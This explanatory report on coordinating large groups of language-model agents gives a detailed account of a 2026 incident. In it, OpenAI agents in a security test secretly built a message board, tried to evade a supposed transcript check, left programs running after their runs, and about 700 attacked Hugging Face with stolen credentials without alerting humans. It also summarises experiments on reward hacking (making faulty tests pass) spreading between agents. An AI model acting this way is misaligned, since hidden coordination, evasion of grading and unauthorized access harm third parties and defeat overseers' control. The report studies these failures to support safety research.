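No published run appears to have coordinated thousands of language-model agents by bidding. The 400 agents in Bansal and colleagues' market made separate purchases and did not have to fit their work together. The auctions that divided up work had two to 13 agents. By comparison, Cursor's hierarchy directed about 300 agents from one set of instructions, and about 2,000 worked on the whole browser. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem but has not explained how they divided the work.

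Some of Zhan and colleagues' 1,024 agents found others to merge their code, which was the closest thing to bidding at this scale, but they still chose their main tasks from a shared board.

### When prices are worth the trouble

The best argument for a market is that agents may know things about a task that a planner does not. Fradkin and Krishnan model the ideal case, in which every agent knows before bidding whether it will succeed. In the earlier example of the charts module, worth 100, the cheap agent succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 5 and the better one 90% of the time at a cost of 30. If their abilities are independent, the market always picks the cheapest agent that can do the job, and the expected gain is

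0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 70 = 82.2

The single owner can reply that trying the cheap agent first, and the better one only after a failure, already gains 79 without bids. Perfect self-knowledge therefore adds only 3.2, the cost of the failed attempts it avoids. It would add much more if attempts were expensive or nobody could detect a failure. But real agents fall far short of perfect self-knowledge, and collecting their bids also uses tokens.

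An owner that pays for all the agents can also copy whichever one is best placed, since it does not need any of them to make a profit. Gemp and colleagues point out that an independent firm would not want to duplicate its own agent, because identical bidders would compete the profit down to zero.

When agents have different owners, a buyer cannot simply inspect a seller's files, but the two can use a price to agree on an exchange. The buyer still has to find out which sellers are good. Bhatt and colleagues tested outsourcing on 240 real tasks and found that it cut costs by 20.3% when the buyer sometimes chose sellers at random, but by only 1.9% when it did not. Without random choices, the buyer had little chance to discover that an unfamiliar seller was cheaper.

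## An investigation of 1,200 agents that organized themselves

In every earlier example, engineers or researchers chose how the agents could communicate, even in groups without a manager. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up their own message board during a security test in which OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. They developed a loose hierarchy and rules for sharing files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

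*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

### How the agents found one another

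The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which proves it succeeded. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own closed-off environment. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave text there for other agents to read.

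On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 60 per agent. Most agents in the test never used the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6% of them.

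Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the flaw. However, they had read a paper about the test and believed the scoring system would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Most of their later projects were attempts to get around this check.

OpenAI was not running such a check. An agent could have passed by submitting the data it already had, but submitting ended its run, so it could not have told the others. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on an obstacle that did not exist. They could not have corrected the mistake by sending each other more messages, because none of them had evidence that there was no check.

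### One coordinator among many

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. Wijk and colleagues call this agent PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of the name it had chosen.

PHASEONE[big] became the coordinator without being appointed. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, so it was probably no more capable than most of the others, but it had the founder's notes and more time to use them. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began telling particular agents what to work on and what to leave to others.

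PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample that small, the true share could be between 17% and 48%.

In a project to learn about the scoring system, PHASEONE[big] put a series of agents in charge, who recruited others to run experiments. A dozen or more agents then sent suggestions and files to one promising recruit. This resembles Cursor's hierarchy of planners, subplanners and workers, except that agents on the board had no fixed superior. About 90% of assignments came from agents other than PHASEONE[big], and an agent could accept work from several agents or from none. Many agents were already working on projects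 before PHASEONE[big] assigned them, so some of this work would probably have happened anyway.

Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators identified eleven main coordinators, all of which had stopped running by early July 12. Activity then fell sharply, but a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, so the fall may not mean that the group depended on its coordinators.

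### Owners, holds and vetoes

Most messages did not direct anyone's work. The investigators sorted them by their wording, so these counts for July 7 to 13 are approximate:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---:|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, plans, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

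There were about ten messages offering information or ideas for each one that coordinated work.

To avoid interfering with one another, the agents developed conventions for shared files and equipment. An owner was the agent responsible for something, and often the only one supposed to change it. A hold was a request for everyone else to leave it alone. An agent planning a risky step could announce it and wait in case another agent issued a veto, which meant the step should not go ahead.

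One case shows these conventions working well. A shared file that a team depended on disappeared, and its owner, an agent the investigators call B, did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only B was supposed to write the file. D recalled that a teammate had once waited in a similar situation and then acted. It tested its copy, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and held back its own changes.

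In another case, an agent proposed a step with higher stakes and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody answered, and it went ahead. An agent sees a new message only when it next reads the board, so 40 seconds of silence is hardly evidence of consent. A harness could have enforced a minimum wait or required approval from the owner of whatever was at risk.

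Nothing enforced the holds either. One agent found that somebody had overwritten a shared collection of files despite its hold, so a job it had prepared would run the wrong code. Another noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold but decided to keep obeying it. Cursor's engineers had similar trouble with agents that ignored a file lock.

### Mailboxes and signatures

The board soon became too long to read. By the evening of July 9, its top-level list took up 14 megabytes, or roughly 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token, far more than fits in a million-token context window. One agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent hit the same problem and apparently invented mailboxes independently.

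This time the idea spread, partly by imitation. One agent saw a mailbox about seven minutes after its creation and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of July 13. The mailboxes partly solved the problem that threatened Zhan and colleagues' shared board, where every agent received every entry.

Another problem was that any agent could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. An agent would publish a key, which others could use to check that later messages came from whoever published the key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages.

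A signature could show that the same agent had sent two messages, but not that the agent had the right to give an order. At least one agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Why agents gave up their own tasks

An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so the others could learn about the scoring system only if an agent risked its own task. Some agents tried to leave behind programs that would report to the board after the agents had stopped. Others ran tests that could crash their own environment or make their task impossible to complete.

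PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent to recruit volunteers for these experiments. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the hidden data and therefore believed the scoring system would fail them. One such agent agreed to an experiment but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent reasoned that fairness required it to continue, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it continued.

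Simple arithmetic shows why such appeals are powerful in a large group. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chance of each of N others by d. The expected number of passes rises if

N × d > p

OpenAI had asked each agent to complete its own task, not to maximize the number of passes. If the goal were to maximize passes, an agent with a 5% chance of passing and 300 others to help should volunteer if the experiment would raise each of the others' chances by more than 0.017 percentage points. Even an agent that was certain to pass should give up its task for a gain of 0.34 points each. The gain per agent needed to justify volunteering shrinks as the group grows.

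The agents also had the wrong value for p. Those that had seen the hidden data put their chances near zero, although they could have passed by submitting it. One agent with a very large remaining budget made this mistake. It worried about forfeiting its chance, but after others told it to go ahead, it concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

Some volunteers did lose their runs. One agent, urged by another, announced a test that might crash it, then never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. But not every agent put the group first. The agent that first suggested leaving reporting programs behind later decided its own was too risky and deleted it minutes before submitting.

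In Jha and colleagues' experiment, agents that earned rewards separately learned to withhold useful information. The agents on the board also had separate tasks and scores, but they shared discoveries freely, and the investigators noticed none trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Separate scoring therefore does not always lead agents to withhold information.

### Why agents joined the attack

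On July 10, an agent posted working Hugging Face passwords or access keys that it had found on the internet. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others left their projects to join in. Of the 533 agents then active on the board that had been there for at least four hours, more than 90% took part.

The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

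| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, three-quarters of the agents showed no sign that they joined because someone had assigned them the work. They read about a breakthrough and expected it to be useful. This let the group change direction within hours, without a planner writing hundreds of instructions.

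It also meant nobody decided whether so many agents should switch. Agents often could not explain how the attack would help them. PHASEONE[big] hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and seems to have lost interest when agents found no connection. During the Navier–Stokes search, OpenAI's staff kept groups apart at first, which would have limited such a rush toward one idea.

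The agents usually recognized that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, citing its impossible task and "peers doing it". Another considered it a serious ethical risk to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and avoided doing so, but kept using the stolen access. At least one refused to take part. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

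The group occasionally restrained its members. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board for permission to write to the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Both apparently believed the board could decide what was allowed, although neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given it that authority.

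### Impossible tasks and training to collaborate

Agents with impossible tasks had the strongest reason to look for help. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

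This explains why agents looked for help but not why they followed one another's requests. A researcher at OpenAI suggested to the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in training and may have taken messages from peers as instructions. One agent's reasoning included the sentence "We should obey collective," which fits this suggestion well. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not allow them to examine the training.

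OpenAI trains its models to delegate and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and believes that they generalized this behavior to channels they improvised themselves. Training sometimes rewarded them for using these channels. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

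Agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May, before the July board existed. OpenAI replaced the software store on July 6, which erased an earlier board, but agents were communicating through the new store two days later. The agents' organization was unplanned, but the main model had probably learned parts of it in training.

Two attempts to reproduce parts of the incident suggest that prompts and surroundings played a role. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often after the experimenters told them they had been trained to collaborate. The experimenters call this crude evidence, since a sentence in a prompt is not the same as training. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one configuration line listing a shared board was enough for some agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened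 the board, so no agent passed a key to another. This may be because agents that are not stuck have little reason to look for others.

Unplanned coordination has also occurred elsewhere. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers while working on web searches. Von Arx and colleagues believe these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

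### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used AI agents to do most of the reading. OpenAI set the period they could study and redacted some details. Nearly all their evidence is from July 7 to 13, so it leaves out most of the earlier boards and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators' records for those seven days are fairly complete. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and estimate that their records cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. The account of who gave work to whom is therefore more reliable than the account of why agents accepted it, which depends on interpreting the agents' reasoning correctly.

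The transcripts came mainly from agents that had used the board, so the investigators could not compare them with similar agents that never found it. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, which might have encouraged agents to persist. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the behavior came from the prompt's wording.

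It is also unclear how well the organization worked. The agents did some things that one agent could not have done alone, such as learning about the scoring system from a program that reported after its author had stopped. But they had not found a general way around the supposed check by July 13, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Running the same agents without PHASEONE[big], or without the board, would help answer this, but the investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

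## Experiments on how errors and cheating spread between agents

The agents in the July 2026 incident took up one another's ideas, but nobody knows how much this changed their behavior. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have cheated even without the board. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting an error or a cheat in one group of agents and comparing it with a group that has none.

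### When an error grows and when it dies out

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim as an infection that agents catch by reading one another's output. In their model, the claim spreads at first if

βρ(A) > δ

- β is the chance, in each round, that an agent adopts the claim from one particular agent that has adopted it and whose output it reads.
- δ is the chance, in each round, that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it.
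- A is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 where one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere.
- ρ(A) is the spectral radius of that table, meaning the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes open to an error multiplies from round to round. If every agent reads k others, ρ is k.

The condition comes from a rule for s_i, the probability that agent i has adopted the claim:

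new s_i = (1 − δ)s_i + (1 − s_i) × [1 − ∏(1 − βs_j)]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it newly adopts the claim from at least one of the agents it reads. As long as few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies their number by about 1 − δ + βρ(A).

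Xie and colleagues tested teams of three to five agents. The table applies their condition to larger groups, using invented values of β = 0.02 and δ = 0.5. This calculation is not from their paper.

| Arrangement | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor per round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 101 agents that all read one another | 100 | 2 | 2.5 |
| One hub exchanging messages with 100 agents | 10 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree with a span of 10, at any size | below 6.33 | below 0.13 | below 0.63 |

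The error grows in the fully connected group and dies out in the other two. A hub can pass an error to 100 agents in one round, but each of them can pass it back only to the hub. The number of routes therefore multiplies by 100 every two rounds, or by an average of 10 per round. In a tree with span b, this per-round factor, ρ, stays below 2√b however many layers there are.

The protection comes from having few agents under each hub, not from having a hub. A single hub with 10,000 agents under it has a ρ of 100, so an error would grow as fast as it would among 101 fully connected agents.

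### Errors planted in small teams

In practice, agents passed on errors much more readily than in this example. Xie and colleagues tested teams built with six common frameworks, planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. Every agent adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth. Agents assigned to review did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

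In the two frameworks with a hub, an error planted in the hub reached every agent because nothing filtered the hub's errors. An error planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because the hub filtered out most of the workers' errors.

This is compatible with the example, where an error in a group with a hub dies out, because the condition describes growth over many rounds, while a hub reaches all its workers in one round. In the example, an error in the hub spreads to an average of two workers in the next round before it fades. If β were 0.67, it would spread to an average of 67.

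Xie and colleagues estimated that value for a hub with four workers, along with a δ of zero. For five fully connected agents, they estimated a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed spread. This is a fairly weak test, because they fitted two parameters to only four points for each topology. They also used a meaningless code word instead of an error, so agents had no reason to correct it. When they fitted the model to records of teams with planted false claims, δ was still at most 0.02, and the model's typical error rose to about 17 percentage points.

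If agents never correct an error, it passes the threshold in any group where messages can circulate, and a tree only slows its spread. The hopeful result in the example depends on agents dropping half of their errors every round, but these teams dropped far fewer.

The condition also fails when messages travel in only one direction. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so under the condition the error should die out. But in the code-word test, an average of 92% of the agents in such a chain adopted the word. False instructions can travel down a hierarchy in the same way.

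### Filtering claims between agents

Xie and colleagues propose a program that intercepts messages between agents and splits each one into separate claims. It compares these with a record of confirmed claims, forwards those that match, and returns those that contradict the record to the sender for correction. In the fastest mode, it forwards uncertain claims with a warning. The balanced mode checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as a hub, and the strict mode checks all uncertain claims.

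| Method | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per such result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, fastest mode | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strict mode | 93% | 57,610 |

Checking only the influential agents' claims worked almost as well as checking every agent's, and used about half the resources. The program had to block errors as well as detect them. When it only detected them, 3% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2% with no defense. The program also needs a reliable source to check against. Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for their tasks, but a team writing new software would have no such reference for most of its decisions.

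The filter may only delay an error in a long project. It cut β from 0.42 to at most 0.07 in one team and from 0.26 to 0.05 in another. But βρ(A) still exceeded δ by 0.07 to 0.15, so the model implies that the number of infected agents would at first double about every five to ten rounds. The experiments were too short to show whether this happens.

### Why studies rank topologies differently

An early study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), found that faulty agents lowered accuracy least in hierarchies, by 5.5 points, compared with 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains. The study attributes this to the agent at the top, which saw several agents' answers to the same subtask and could notice when one differed from the rest. A planner that gives every worker a different task cannot compare answers in this way.

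Hierarchies did much worse in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which tested faults in the messages between agents. In matched runs, hierarchies and chains each failed about 95% of the time, compared with 32% for flat teams. The flat teams had a second, direct path for the evidence, so an agent could still receive it when one message went missing. This advantage mostly disappeared when the fault occurred before the evidence reached the second path.

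An error can do more damage in a longer pipeline. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted an error in the first stage of pipelines three to seven stages long. Three kinds of error, including conflicting outputs, corrupted every later stage that the test counted. An ambiguous instruction did somewhat less damage, because agents partly recovered from it. Faulty tool results did not spread, because the agents redid the calculation themselves. Damage grew with depth partly because the test was built so that each stage used the previous stage's result.

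### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent that repeats a false claim may be unable to tell that it is false. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) instead studied conduct that the agents' instructions clearly forbade. It reports 17 preregistered experiments, mainly with six commercial models. Its total of 20,111 agents includes each agent once for every round it took part in, and about 80% of that total ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

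Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The harness marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

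The agents in these teams came up with the cheats themselves, so teammates might have cheated because they faced the same problem rather than because they saw another agent cheat. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted records. When the record contained one accepted cheat, the share of agents that cheated was 96% for GPT-5.6-Luna (44% without the accepted cheat), 86% for GPT-4.1 (9%) and 58% for GPT-5.6-Terra (17%). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

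Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view came largely from one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated with this sentence in their instructions, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated. In another test, adding a line that said an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but the cheat also shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Removing rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

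Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat appeared in the record without a label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

Cheating also carried over to a second problem whose record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task, as Cursor's planners do, may therefore prevent most of the carry-over.

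### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The record did not mark any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Cheating was more common among agents with a cheating neighbor (44%) than among the rest (2%).

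About 21 of the 191 unplanted agents (11%) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so it did not start all of the cheating. Some agents may have started cheating after seeing honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when shown an empty record.

Vaid arranged some networks in clusters, where an agent's neighbors were also one another's neighbors, and linked the agents in other networks at random. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment was too small to show whether this difference was real. Under Xie and colleagues' condition, cheating should grow equally fast at first in both, because every agent has six neighbors and ρ is 6. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.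 On a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

### Cheating passed from planners to workers

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating can spread down a hierarchy (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*). They trained small models until they often cheated on programming tests, then had two of these models write plans for other models to carry out. With the more influential planner, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on up to 41% of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro on up to 20% and Claude Opus 5 on up to 3%. With an honest planner, the rate was at most 1%.

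Cheating also spread through examples of code. After reading ten submissions by one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed a problem and received feedback from the tests, it cheated up to about a quarter of the time. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models cheated and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so neither company's models are immune as a group.

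Hu and colleagues give a condition for cheating to keep spreading after the original cheater has left. Suppose each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed the tests. If θ is its chance of cheating when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its chance of passing honestly when none is, a small share of cheats grows if

kθ / u > 1

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.56 on an easy task (u = 0.9), so cheating declines. On a harder task (u = 0.4), the ratio is 1.25 and cheating grows, because agents produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In some of the experimental chains, the comments justifying the cheat also became more persuasive as agents rewrote the code.

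An orchestrator can make the problem worse without cheating itself. Several of the orchestrators Hu and colleagues tested gave more work to a cheating agent than to an honest version of the same agent, probably because the cheating agent had a better record on the tests. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheating solutions but also rejected some honest ones. Most reviewers let more cheating solutions through when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

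### Harmful instructions and unfinished work

Agents can also pass on instructions that tell the recipient to spread them further. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find such messages, then planted them in teams of six programming agents. Some messages promoted a harmless cause, such as protecting whales, and others a harmful goal. The harmful ones generally spread less, and several models resisted them completely. Few messages spread well when they had to pass through an intermediary to reach the rest of the team.

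In longer chains, where agents met briefly in pairs, many messages changed as agents restated them. Some lost their original goal but kept spreading. Agents with no task were more susceptible to the messages than agents with one. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all transmission, even when the experimenters searched for messages that could overcome the warning.

Agents may be more likely to do something prohibited when they take over unfinished work than when a message asks them to do it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents take over tasks in which a previous agent was about to take a prohibited action. Across four model setups, the new agents completed the action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points lower when they received the same harmful request directly, and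 they took the action in at most one scenario when they received a normal task.

This matters for any harness that replaces a failed agent and gives the replacement the old history. But Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the harmful histories and tested only one hand-off, so they did not observe harmful behavior spreading through many agents.

### Teams compared with the same model alone

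A team can also behave worse than its members would alone even when no cheat has been planted in it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. In ten tasks, they had to write consulting proposals, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. In the other two, they had to write software to recommend news articles and to choose treatments for hospital patients.

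With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, but it was still 2.27 points after the experimenters removed the refusals. People who rated a sample without knowing which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

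Shen and colleagues suggest two causes, based on their reading of the transcripts. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents that did raise concerns often got no reply, and other agents stopped emailing them. The first cause is an example of a requirement getting lost when a manager divides the work.

The gap varied little across 90 team structures with 3 to 16 agents. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting and hospital tasks but stayed the same on the news task. Shen and colleagues did not find the same gap with two GPT models, so working in a team does not always produce it.

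### Choosing a topology, and the gap in the evidence on deep hierarchies

These experiments support giving each orchestrator few workers and limiting communication between workers when the main danger is that one worker's mistake will spread to the others. They also support checking orchestrators more carefully than workers, because a hierarchy gives little protection against a bad plan that reaches many workers through normal instructions.

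A shared file can carry ethical limits and other general rules directly to the workers. But if every agent can edit it, each worker has a route to every other, and the group is close to fully connected, whatever its organization chart shows. Restricting who can edit the file would avoid this. Shared code raises the same concern. Cursor's workers could not message one another, but they worked from copies of the same program and could copy a bad solution from it.

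None of these studies planted errors in a hierarchy with several layers of orchestrators and hundreds of workers. Vaid's 256 agents had no managers, and the seven-stage pipelines had no branches. The studies therefore don't show whether summaries passed up a hierarchy remove errors or only remove the doubts that workers expressed about them, or how often a planner in the middle corrects a bad instruction before passing it on. Experimenters could plant the same error at the top, middle or bottom of a three-layer hierarchy, with and without shared files, and measure how many workers adopt it and how long it lasts.

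## Delegated authority and human oversight

An orchestrator that assigns a task usually hands over some authority with it. In the spreadsheet program, the planner for file formats might receive permission to read old files that customers have sent in, $500 to spend on tokens, the right to start its own workers, and responsibility for the result. Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that existing systems tend to divide the work without settling who has authority over it and who is responsible for it.

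Delegating reduces a planner's budget but not its permissions. A planner that starts with $500 and gives each of 31 workers $10 has $190 left, but it can let all 31 read the same file without losing its own access. The planner also remains responsible for the file formats after it has assigned every part of the work to others.

The right to delegate can multiply the other kinds of authority. Suppose the harness copies a spending limit to each new agent instead of dividing it. An orchestrator with a $500 limit starts 31 planners, and each planner starts 31 workers. The 993 agents can spend $496,500 in total without any agent exceeding its limit.

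### One permission at three levels

Suppose a person lets the orchestrator read the customers' files on two conditions: agents may use only copies with the names removed, and access ends on Friday. The orchestrator passes the permission to the file-format planner, which passes it to a worker.

An orchestrator that shares its own access key with a worker can give it more access than its task requires. For example, a worker that only needs to read 20 old files could also delete invoices if the key allows changes to billing records.

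A planner can also leave out the conditions on a permission when it passes that permission to a worker. If the planner specifies only that the worker may read customer files, the worker might copy a file containing names into the shared workspace.

Finally, the permission can remain in effect after the task ends. For example, the worker might save the key in a test script that might still be running on Monday.

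Tomašev and colleagues' remedy is for each agent to issue a new, narrower permission instead of sharing its own. If P is the set of actions an agent may take and t is the time its permission ends, then

P(worker) ⊆ P(planner) ⊆ P(orchestrator)

t(worker) ≤ t(planner) ≤ t(orchestrator)

An ordinary program can enforce these rules even if the prompts omit them. The worker would get a read-only key to 20 files, with the names already removed, that expires after two hours. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the program should cancel its permission and every permission derived from it.

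*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further limits, including a cap on how many times agents can pass on a permission. A cap of two would let the worker use the permission but not share it. This limits how far down the hierarchy the permission can go, but not how many agents can receive it, so 31 planners and 961 workers could still all have it. Another option is to require approval from several parties, such as two out of three. That adds little protection if the approvers are copies of one model that make the same mistake.

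*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that each permission name both the human owner and the agent that may use it. Other agents could not use a copied permission, as long as the service checks who is presenting it. The proposal also separates ownership from delegation, so the link to the responsible human remains after the agent's right to act expires.

Agents can do more than intended even when nobody delegates too much authority to them. OpenAI gave many agents one shared credential for installing software packages. In May 2026, some agents used it to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any flaw. In June, other agents exploited a flaw to exchange the shared credential for an administrator's, and one created a permanent account. Agents kept this access until early July. Narrower credentials would have made it harder to leave messages, but they might not have stopped the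 June attack, because the software accepted a forged request with an invalid signature.

Once the worker has read a customer's file, no one can revoke that information, and the worker can still repeat it in a report after its key expires.

### What the DeepMind framework proposes

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to keep dividing a task until somebody can verify each part, for instance with a test or a formal proof. This suits the file formats, because a test can show whether an old file opens correctly. It works less well for qualities of the whole. In Shen and colleagues' consulting teams, agents that wrote one part of a plan did not consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could also split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless.

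Under one proposal for long delegation chains, each agent checks the agents directly below it and sends a signed report upward. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A checks how well B monitors C instead of monitoring C directly. This keeps monitoring manageable, but A depends on B's judgment, and the signature proves who wrote the report, not whether it is accurate.

Tomašev and colleagues report no tests of the framework, though other studies are relevant to parts of it. The case for automatic verification is fairly good, at least for mathematics and programming, but the case for their markets is weaker. They expect central lists of agents and skills to stop working at large scale, and recommend that agents bid for tasks instead. But nobody has published a run that coordinates thousands of language-model agents this way. The framework also relies on reputations, and Tomašev and colleagues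 point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy work.

### Who answers for a delegated agent

Suppose the company buys its charts module from another firm, whose agent hands part of the work to a third firm's agent. The company has no contract with the third firm. Under the arrangement Tomašev and colleagues describe, the company would claim any loss from its supplier, even if the third firm was at fault, and the supplier would try to recover the money from the third firm.

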